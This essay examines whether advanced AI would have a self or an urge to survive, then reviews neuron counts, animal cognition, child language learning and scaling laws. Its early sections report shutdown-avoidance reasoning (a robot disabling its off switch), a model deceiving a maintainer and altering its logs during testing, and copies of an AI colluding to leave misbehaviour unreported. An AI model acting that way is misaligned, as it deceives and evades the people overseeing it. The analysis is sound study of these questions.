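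*How and why to read Drexler on AI* treats the rejection of the single agent as central to his thinking, and argues that his vision is at least possible and desirable, if not inevitable. If it is possible, then intelligence doesn't have to come with a self. But companies may still build agents. They already sell agents that work on a computer for hours, because customers save little time if they have to approve every step. Drexler could reply that even a task that takes hours eventually ends. However, if someone connects AI services with a program that keeps choosing the next task, the whole system may behave like an agent even though none of its parts does.

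### Drives that need no human nature

*The Basic AI Drives* (Steve Omohundro, 2008) and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued that ordinary planning would be enough to produce an urge to survive, even without evolution.

The first of the two parts of Bostrom's argument is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and still care only about counting grains of sand, just as someone can learn everything there is to know about cutting diamonds without coming to want one. Some philosophers reply that a fully rational being would recognise what is good and be moved by it. Even if they are right, a machine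 could lack that sort of rationality and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals training will produce.

The second part, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reasons to use the same means. For almost any goal, it helps to stay in operation, keep the goal unchanged, think better and control more resources. In Omohundro's example, a robot built to play chess would resist being unplugged because it couldn't win games while unplugged. It wouldn't need to feel fear to do this.

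Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver as much coffee as possible, and it expects to deliver 1,000 cups over the next year if it stays on. There is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts, and disabling the switch would take as long as delivering five cups. The robot can expect to deliver 900 cups (0.9 × 1,000) if it leaves the switch alone and 995 if it disables it, so it would disable the switch.

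Suppose the robot's goal covers only the cup it is carrying. The chance that someone switches it off in the next minute is one in 100,000, and the chance that it spills the coffee while tampering with the switch is one in 1,000. The robot is more likely to deliver the coffee if it leaves the switch alone. Whether a robot has reason to prevent its own shutdown therefore depends on how far ahead its goal extends, which is a point in favour of Drexler's bounded services.

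An AI given a bounded task can still take harmful steps to complete it. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed. During cyber-security testing, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented several identities, tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which seems right. The deception was useful for the task, but the incident doesn't show that the model had a goal of continuing to exist after the test. The model may also have been imitating the many descriptions of con artists in its training text.

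Even if instrumental convergence is right, the drive for self-preservation it predicts differs somewhat from the human one. The coffee robot would agree to be scrapped if its replacement would deliver more coffee, whereas few people would agree to die so that a more productive successor could have their job.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, but they don't base this on human-like motives. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, arguing that a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry that makes people vengeful. They are just as critical of the idea that an AI will carry on like a runaway lawnmower, unaware that people would object. They think an AI that was good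 at predicting the world would know what people wanted, but they worry that it wouldn't care.

They think that both mistakes come from the belief that a mind has to work like a human one to work at all. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because machines lacked intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and in 1997 it beat him in a match. Deep Blue found its moves by searching through huge numbers of positions, and it had no feelings about chess even though it acted as though it wanted to win.

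Deep Blue showed goal-directed behaviour without human emotion, but it had no urge to survive. It did nothing to stop IBM from retiring it after the match, because it could consider only chess moves. Instrumental convergence applies only to a system that can represent its own shutdown and work out how shutdown would affect its goal.

### Is the rational agent an idealised human?

In reply to the argument from planning, Drexler points out that models of rational agents are themselves anthropomorphic, because people invented them as idealised models of humans.

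The best-known of these models comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s they considered someone who chooses between gambles and whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Given any two gambles, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- The preferences don't go round in circles.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
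- Mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and were maximising the average utility they could expect. The usual reason to expect an AI to meet these conditions is that breaking them can leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps it has what it started with and is three pennies poorer. Developers or competitors would presumably get rid of a habit like that.

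Drexler is right about the history, but a theorem about preferences applies to anything that has preferences, regardless of who inspired it. A better argument for his view is that the theorem requires an agent to be able to compare any two outcomes. A translation program has no preferences about whether Peru should build a dam or whether anyone will run the program tomorrow, so nobody can exploit such preferences to take money from it.

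The theorem also doesn't show that a consistent system must have lasting goals. As the AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out, any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, such as one that gives the highest score to exactly what the system did. To show that advanced AI will have lasting goals, one needs a further argument about how people build it. Perhaps the most plausible is that long projects are valuable, so developers will reward systems for overcoming obstacles over weeks or months. That argument depends on markets and training methods, so its conclusion could be true of AI in practice without being true of intelligence in general.

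Rao's more basic objection, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, is that terms derived from human experience are so ill-posed when applied to AI that a sentence using them can read well and mean nothing. This is a fair worry about the word "self", but an "urge to survive" is easier to define, because we can check whether a system changes its plans to avoid being shut down.

### Agency without a mind

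Whether current systems are agents depends partly on what an agent is. Fourie explains that, on what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the standard view, an agent needs mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause it to act. Floridi prefers to treat agency as a matter of degree. In his work with Jeff Sanders, its main features are interactivity (a system and its surroundings affect each other), autonomy (the system can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptability (experience can change the rules it follows). He regards AI as agency without intelligence. A dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what a plate is, and in his view an AI system can likewise succeed at much harder tasks without understanding them.

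Enactivists, at the other extreme, base agency on the way living things maintain themselves. They require an agent to mark out its own boundary, to have standards of success that come from its own conditions of existence, and to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. A bacterium meets all three requirements, since it builds its own membrane, needs food to stay alive and swims towards sugar. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude that current language models are not agents. Enactivism ties agency to survival more closely than the other theories do, but it counts against the agency claim because it implies that a language model isn't the sort of thing that could have an urge to survive.

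Floridi and the enactivists could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. This disagreement matters little to victims of a cyber-attack, so Fourie suggests separating legal agency from moral agency. A company can sign contracts and be liable for damage without having a conscience, and he argues that the law could allow AI systems a similar status.

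Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks it is a mistake to look for a mind in these systems. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares them to mirrors that reflect human thought from the data we have recorded. A mirror can show a face when there is nobody behind the glass. It also distorts, showing most clearly what people have recorded most often. The metaphor works well for a chatbot that expresses fear of death, but less well for a system that can send emails or use other tools, because a reflection can't act outside the mirror.

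Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also call it "fundamentally misconceived" to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. They think a model is a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a boiler is drawing on what thousands of plumbers and homeowners have written. Farrell and colleagues compare large models to earlier inventions such as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, write in *AI as Social Technology* that it is a "category error" to think of the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

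Comparing AI to social technologies such as libraries and bureaucracies explains a good deal about a model that answers questions, since a library doesn't acquire goals as it grows. But some social technologies may also be agents. In Christian List's theory of group agency, an agent is anything that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act accordingly. List argues that well-organised firms, courts and states are agents in this sense. If he is right, a bureaucracy can be both a social technology and an agent, and so could an AI system.

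### The character and whatever plays it

The wishes a chatbot expresses might belong to a character rather than to the system that produces the text. Shanahan and two colleagues developed this idea in a 2023 paper on role play. In one of their examples, the game of twenty questions, a human player chooses an object at the start and sticks to it. A language model can output "I've thought of something" without having settled on an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Shanahan and his colleagues conclude that the model can still play many possible characters at first, and that the conversation narrows them down. A reasoning model can avoid the problem by writing an object down in its chain of thought, but it won't necessarily do so.

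On this view, a model that asks not to be switched off is playing a character who doesn't want to be switched off. But as Shanahan and his colleagues note, a system that plays such a character and can also use email or a bank account could do as much harm as one that really wanted to survive.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turn this idea into a more detailed theory. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge number of characters, including real people, fictional heroes and robots, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as a reader can discuss what Hamlet wants.

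The theory predicts that training a model on a response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response, so developers should ask what sort of character that is. This would explain the otherwise strange result that a model trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too. When researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code explicitly, the resulting model wasn't broadly malicious, because writing insecure code when asked to isn't malicious.

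Marks and colleagues therefore disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about revenge. They think that if the Assistant came to believe people had mistreated it, the model might portray a resentful Assistant, which might then sabotage its developers. Yudkowsky and Soares object to assuming human-like emotions "without further argument", but training on human text provides one. This training supports the agency claim better than anything about intelligence itself does. It also limits the claim to systems trained on human text, because others would have no human characters to draw on. The programs that taught themselves chess and Go from scratch, for example, play to win without any persona.

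Even if the Assistant is human-like, there may be something else behind it. Marks and colleagues discuss several possibilities:

| View | Where goals come from | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, because the model is a neutral simulator | Yes |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that switches between them | Mostly |
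| Faithful actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant and stays in role | Yes, while the role lasts |
| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character, who bends the role to its own ends | No |
| Narrative | The story the model is telling, in which the Assistant might be due for a fall | No |
| Shoggoth | The model itself, an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons | No |

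The shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. AI researchers often draw it wearing a smiley-face mask to represent the view that the friendly Assistant is an act put on by a different agent underneath. If this view were right, we could infer little from the Assistant's friendliness about what the system would do in a new situation, because the agent underneath could stop pretending.

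Marks and colleagues doubt the shoggoth view for two main reasons. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already had. Reusing existing characters is also simpler than building a new agent, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for walking, swimming and flying. They also report that a post-trained model behaves much like a base model when its input has no chat formatting. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file.

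Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the view that the model is a purely neutral simulator. They wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for a program to poison a city's water supply. They then had the model finish the *user's* message, including the result of the flip. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In a larger set of such tests, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The trained model therefore seems to favour the outcome the Assistant would prefer, even when it is writing the user's words.

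The persona selection model is difficult to refute because its defenders can usually find a character to fit a behaviour. Few educated adults would say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, but when a language model does, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is trying and failing to portray a competent assistant. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour counts as support for the theory and other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, its defenders need to specify in advance what would count against it. Marks and colleagues admit that they are unsure how complete their account is, and that much longer post-training could make it less accurate.

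A human-like character might also depend on thoughts that no human could have. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can have alien goals that people can describe. They are more interested in whether models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They prove that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions could name, but experiments would have to test whether trained models use any of the unnameable ones.

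### Counting individuals

The urge to survive requires something whose survival is at stake, and it's obvious what that is in a person but not in an AI system. In *The Pando Problem*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that share one root system. Each trunk looks like an individual because it can be cut down without felling the others, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. We don't ask whether it was the mountaineer Reinhold Messner's body, his mind or his love of climbing that reached the top of Everest, because these go together in a person, whereas the corresponding parts of an AI system can be separated.

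Kulveit suggests several things that could count as the individual, and survival would mean something different for each:

- A single conversation survives only as long as someone continues it.
- A model survives as long as a copy of its parameters exists, even if nobody is running it.
- A model family, such as the successive versions of Claude, can survive the replacement of every parameter if the name and character stay much the same.
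- A character could move to a different company's model if someone trained that model on enough of its conversations.
- A loose collective of similar AI systems could outlast any of its members.

An AI that "wanted to survive" might try to prolong a chat, steal a file or influence the training of its successor. Developers who guarded only against theft could miss the other two.

Software is routinely copied, which makes it harder to say what counts as the same AI agent. Suppose a developer runs two copies of an agent with the same memories, lets them work separately for a week and then deletes one. If the agent's goal was to finish a proof, it has lost only some computing power. If its goal was to receive a reward itself, the two copies may be rivals as soon as they separate. If the developer instead combined what both had learned into one system, it would be hard to say whether either copy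 had died. The philosopher Derek Parfit used similar thought experiments about people to argue that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which someone could have with more than one successor.

Philosophers disagree about which of these things, if any, would be a mind. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), David Chalmers and, separately, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman rejected the model as a candidate because one model behaves so incoherently across contexts. The paper defends a compromise, in which a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces its behaviour when it adopts a particular persona. This mind would persist between conversations, whereas a mind identified with a single conversation would end with it, even though the mechanisms behind it remained. But two simultaneous conversations with the same persona may share no memories, which would be very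 odd for one human mind.

Kulveit thinks that assuming an AI is a human-like individual can lead to two opposite mistakes. It can make people expect more stable goals than AI systems have, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on context. It can also make them overlook cooperation between systems that look separate. To illustrate the second mistake, he suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fence. You can stage a fight, but it's hard to have a real one, because you know what each hand is about to do.

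Whether copies of an AI system would cooperate with each other matters for safety plans that set AI systems against each other. In a standard game, two players each choose to cooperate or betray. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, but if only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Against a stranger, betrayal scores more whatever the stranger does. Two exact copies that receive the same information and don't choose at random will do the same thing, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice will cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational, since neither choice causes the other. But if developers were relying on one copy to report the other's misbehaviour, cooperation between the copies could leave it unreported.

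A single running system might not be unified either. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, considers what conscious AI might be like if it is possible. A person on a wet park bench sees trees, feels the damp and remembers when the trees were smaller, all as parts of one experience. According to global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness, these parts are unified because the brain broadcasts selected information to many of its parts at once. A robot could have several workspaces that only partly overlap. Its experience of the trees might then be unified with its feeling of the damp, and that feeling with its memory, but not the trees with the memory, so the number of bodies would not settle the number of conscious subjects.

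Schwitzgebel also wonders whether human consciousness is as unified as it seems, since introspection may impose a unity that wasn't there before. His argument is about experience rather than goals, and a system with fragmented experience could still pursue one plan effectively. But the argument weakens the assumption that a capable mind must have a single self.

### Societies of agents

Intelligence might also grow by adding members to a group instead of enlarging one mind. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that it has always grown this way. Language let people accumulate knowledge that no individual had to rediscover. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any of their members lived. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how they affected the wider economy, and the paper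 describes the accounting system as "functionally more intelligent than he was". Evans and his colleagues expect billions of people and an even larger number of AI agents to form a society that grows like a city. An agent with a hard problem could split into copies, give each a different part of the work and combine the results.

They think the same thing happens inside a single model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to ordinary chat models, then had another AI label their chains of thought. For chains of similar length, those of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were about 35 percentage points more likely to include questions followed by answers than those of its ordinary counterpart, and about 21 points more likely to include shifts in perspective. In a separate experiment, a small base model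 rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question itself and shift perspective without being trained to do so. Small models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

These results suggest that arguing helps a model to reason, but they don't show that a model contains several thinkers. Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as text that *simulates* an exchange between perspectives. A single person can also argue with themselves, for example by muttering "wait, that can't be right" while doing a sum.

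The historical argument is less convincing as a forecast. Human intelligence may have grown through society because nobody could enlarge a brain or copy an expert. Engineers can enlarge an AI model and copy it, so they could make individual systems more capable and also have more of them work together. Evans and colleagues may be right that a single enormous mind is unlikely, but they don't rule it out.

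A society of agents can also act as one. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had acted together in the attack on Hugging Face. Similarly, an army can conquer a country even though its thousands of members have their own wishes. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez would object that only the soldiers really act, and that we speak of the army's intentions only by analogy. But the country is conquered whether or not the army itself has intentions. So even if advanced AI turns out to be many agents, they could still act towards a common aim, which might belong to the group rather than to any agent in it.

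Evans and colleagues propose managing such societies with institutions. A courtroom works because the judge, lawyers and jury have well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and the group suggests that AI systems with different values could check one another in a similar way. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. This seems better than relying on every agent to be virtuous, but human institutions also depend on their members having different interests. As with Kulveit's toothpick fight, a trial might not be a real contest if the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer were all copies of one model.

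## Evidence from brains, animals and children

Evans and colleagues think that human intelligence grew through language and institutions. A simpler explanation is that our ancestors' brains got bigger. If brain growth explains most of the increase, human intelligence is itself a product of scaling, which makes it more plausible that scaling could make machines more intelligent than us.

### Counting neurons

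Textbooks used to say that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, but the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel could not find out who had counted them. She and her colleague Roberto Lent invented a quick way to count, called the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this* describes how researchers break up preserved tissue in a salty detergent that destroys the cells' membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. They mix the liquid evenly, count the nuclei in a few small samples and multiply to estimate the total number of cells, since each cell has one nucleus. A stain that attaches only to nuclei from neurons shows what share of the cells were neurons. According to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, the results are similar to those of stereology, an older and slower method that uses thin slices of tissue.

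The human brain has an average of 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. The 86 billion figure comes from only four brains, all from men, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true figure could be from 61 to 99 billion. Across that range, humans have far more neurons than gorillas and orangutans. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports about three times as many.

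Herculano-Houzel's main discovery was that brain weight increases faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. A rodent species with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are larger too. A primate species with ten times as many neurons has a brain only about 11 times as heavy. By her calculation, a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms, while a primate would need one not much lighter than ours. In 2009 she concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. A later paper from her group, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, found that our ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate, and not the highest. The paper suggests that other apes can't get enough energy from their food to support more neurons, and that our ancestors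 overcame this limit. Herculano-Houzel thinks they did so by cooking.

This is good evidence for a biological version of the growth claim, but dissolving a brain to count its neurons destroys the connections between them, so two brains with the same number of neurons and very different connections would give the same count. Outside the primates, the number of neurons is also a poor guide to intelligence. African elephants have about 257 billion, although nearly all are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Long-finned pilot whales seem to have more than twice as many neurons in the cortex as we do, but they have not developed technology like ours.

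Breeding experiments can test the effect of brain size more directly. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) examined female guppies from lines bred for larger or smaller brains. The lines differed by more than 15% in brain mass relative to body size, and the larger brains had correspondingly more neurons. Large-brained guppies had also done better on some earlier tests of learning. So a modestly larger brain can make a fish somewhat cleverer, but this falls far short of explaining why humans write books and other apes don't.

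### More capacity or a special ability

Psychologists have often looked for a special ability that only humans evolved, such as grammar or an understanding of other minds. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) reject these "silver bullet" theories. They think a genetic increase in information capacity is enough to explain what makes human thinking unique. Information capacity is how much information a brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time.

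If they are right, other animals should manage simple versions of feats thought to be uniquely human and fail as the load increases. One study gave a child and a bonobo similar experience of spoken language and a keyboard of symbols, then tested both for nine months from the age of two. The child's average utterance grew from 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. Yet the bonobo could tell a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water. He struggled with requests that named two things at once, such as peas and sweet potatoes, which suggests that he understood word order but couldn't hold enough in memory.

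Species should also differ on tasks that involve nothing distinctively human. In one such task, an animal finds food by choosing the odd one out of three wooden objects. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average to reach 90% accuracy, chimpanzees needed 2,208 and monkeys 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials.

A small increase in capacity can also make a new kind of thought possible. For example, noticing that ABAB repeats AB requires holding four items in mind. A creature that could hold only three would never notice the repetition, however long it practised. Cantlon and Piantadosi see a parallel with AI, where simple, general methods with more computing power have often beaten systems that experts designed for one task.

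The weak point is that capacity is hard to measure separately from the performance it is meant to explain, and Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that measuring it directly is a challenge. A child who solves the odd-one-out puzzle may also know the words "same" and "different" and have played similar games. Chimpanzees that had learned symbols for those words reasoned better about relations than chimpanzees that hadn't. The children's lead might therefore come partly from what other people had taught them.

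Even if the theory is right, it doesn't put every animal on one scale. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that species' specialised abilities rule out a single definition of intelligence for all of them. Many songbirds, for example, have an excellent memory for sequences.

### What culture adds to a brain

The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people overrate the individual brain. He attributes human brilliance to the sharing of information across communities and generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans evolved to be unusually good at learning from each other, and that accumulated knowledge accounts for much of the rest of their intelligence.

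Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. They used 16 tasks, a set that *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* calls the most comprehensive available for primates. The physical tasks included tracking a reward as the experimenter moved the cup that hid it, picking the larger of two amounts, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included trying to open a tube after watching someone else do it, and following a person's gaze or pointing finger.

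The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes about 35%. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports Herrmann's conclusion that this counts against a general difference in intelligence, because such a difference should have put the children ahead on the physical tasks too.

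Cantlon and Piantadosi reasonably reply that children of two and a half are too young for this comparison. They cite the view that an ape can do anything a child under about three can do, and that children then start to handle more complex relations. The social tasks may also have favored the children, since the experimenters were human.

Results from monkeys further complicate the brain-size explanation. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on the same tasks, even though the monkeys' brains are several times smaller. Perhaps extra neurons matter less than Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest, or perhaps the tasks are too easy to reveal the advantages of a bigger brain.

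Long multiplication shows how culture can let a brain solve harder problems without any increase in its capacity. Few people can work out 347 × 86 in their heads, because they lose track of the intermediate results. A ten-year-old can do it on paper, one digit at a time, keeping only a couple of numbers in mind at each step. The child learned the numerals and the method from other people, and probably couldn't have invented them in a lifetime.

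*Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of marks that Ice Age hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe. Producing these sequences took roughly as much information capacity as producing the earliest stage of protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which appeared about 35,000 years later. If people had that capacity all along, the later growth in what humans could do must have come mostly from culture.

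The two explanations can also work together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both lived under similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that species with more chances to learn from others evolve brains that are better at learning in general, though a comparison of two species can't rule out other causes.

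Culture only partly supports the growth claim. It gave people more to learn from, which is like having more data, but it also gave them better methods, such as the algorithm for long multiplication. Human history therefore doesn't clearly show growth from data and computing power alone.

### Ravens and octopuses

Apes, monkeys and humans have similar brains because they inherited them from common ancestors. Researchers have to study more distantly related animals to find out whether capable thinking needs that sort of brain.

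Our last common ancestor with birds lived about 320 million years ago. Birds have no layered cortex like ours, and their neurons are small and tightly packed. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams. In the raven study, eight hand-raised ravens took a version of Herrmann's tests, and by four months old they did about as well as adult apes on most of them. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that crows and their relatives match primates on many tasks because they have similar densities of neurons. But a chimpanzee has several times as many neurons in its cortex as a raven has in the corresponding region, so capacity alone doesn't obviously predict that the two would perform similarly.

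Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, worm-like animal. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms, which can make some movements without the brain. Octopuses can learn to open jars, and some carry coconut shells around to hide in later. Most live for only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they do all this without a long childhood and with little or no culture.

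These animals show that flexible problem-solving doesn't require a mammal's brain, and the octopus shows that most of the processing can happen outside the brain. That counts against assuming that a capable machine must be built like us. But no octopus has reached human ability, so this evidence doesn't show that a mind organized like an octopus's could reach it.

There are too few independent lineages to say much more. Fairly clever animals have evolved in three lineages, mammals, birds and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), and only one of these has produced a technological civilisation. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* argues that recent research makes human intelligence look less exceptional than people thought, but nobody can tell from one civilisation whether there are other routes to one, or how common they would be. All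 three lineages also have neurons, bodies to keep alive and a history of natural selection. Language models have none of these, and studying the three lineages can't show what minds are like without them.

### How much a child hears

Large language models are trained on far more language than a child hears, which suggests that they don't learn as children do. A child hears at most about 100 million words by early adolescence. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of models it released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many.

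*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller gap, with models typically needing 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children. The Qwen3 ratio exaggerates the gap in one respect, because Qwen3 was trained on more than a model would need just to speak English. Its training text covers more than a hundred languages, computer code and a great deal of specialist knowledge.

A common objection is that children learn from much more than words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has pointed out how much information they take in through their eyes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the total is about 115 trillion bytes. Qwen3's training text, at about four bytes per token, is 144 trillion bytes, so by this estimate the child has received nearly as much data.

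However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One second of looking at a wall is much like the next, while a page of text may contain something new in every sentence. Children who are born blind also learn to talk without much delay, so visual data can't explain how children learn language from trillions fewer words than language models do. The objection about visual data is stronger for common sense about objects and space than for grammar. A count of bytes also leaves out children's ability to ask questions, or to drop things and see what happens.

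### Models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge tests the comparison by limiting models to about as many words as a child encounters. Since 2023, it has been open to researchers who train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The standard grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people score nearly 90%.

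*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed these models and related ones. The best, the 2024 winner GPT-BERT, scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, which looks close to human. The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who had heard only simple questions might move the first one and say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat chance on questions like this. Children have adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

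Some results are more favourable to the models. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, found that models trained on child-sized amounts of data learn many constructions, including some that look identical on the surface. An example of such a pair is "so heavy that it sank" and "so sure that it sank". So the models learn a good deal of grammar from that much data, but apparently not all that a child does.

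Bazin and colleagues also found that the type of training text made little consistent difference. Two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, got the same BLiMP score, although one was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer that models and children learn in different ways, since children are surrounded by speech. This is suggestive, but no one has tested whether children would learn equally well from language like Wikipedia's. In some societies, small children also learn to talk even though adults rarely speak to them directly.

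Progress has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 2025 round's 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT's average on the language tasks. The 2026 round is still going on. On 6 May, the best English BLiMP score in that track was 80.75% (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026), compared with GPT-BERT's 86%. More entries could still come in, though, and the rules on repetition have tightened since 2024. Models may now process at most ten times the size of their training text, counting repeats (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026), which is still generous because a child doesn't go through the same input ten times.

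In 2025 the organisers also compared the entries' scores with the compute used to train them. They found no strong relationship in the two text-only tracks, and the best methods changed what the model had to predict or how its parts fitted together. The entries used many different methods, so this wasn't a controlled test of compute, but the results give no sign that more compute can make up for training on only as many words as a child encounters.

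## What more data and compute have done for AI performance

Commercial developers train their models on more words than a child hears, and they have kept increasing both the size of the models and the amount of text. The results are the best evidence for the growth claim. Since about 2020, developers have been able to predict some of these results with a formula.

### A formula for prediction error

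In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error falls smoothly as the model gets bigger. Developers responded by building enormous models, most of which they trained on only about 300 billion tokens. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested whether that was a good way to spend a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. They then fitted this formula to the results:

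L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take minus its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers. A loss of 2 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14%.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. "She ordered a" could continue with "coffee" or "taxi".
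- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- A, B, α and β are constants that make the formula fit the results. The larger α and β are, the faster the extra loss shrinks as the model and its training text grow.

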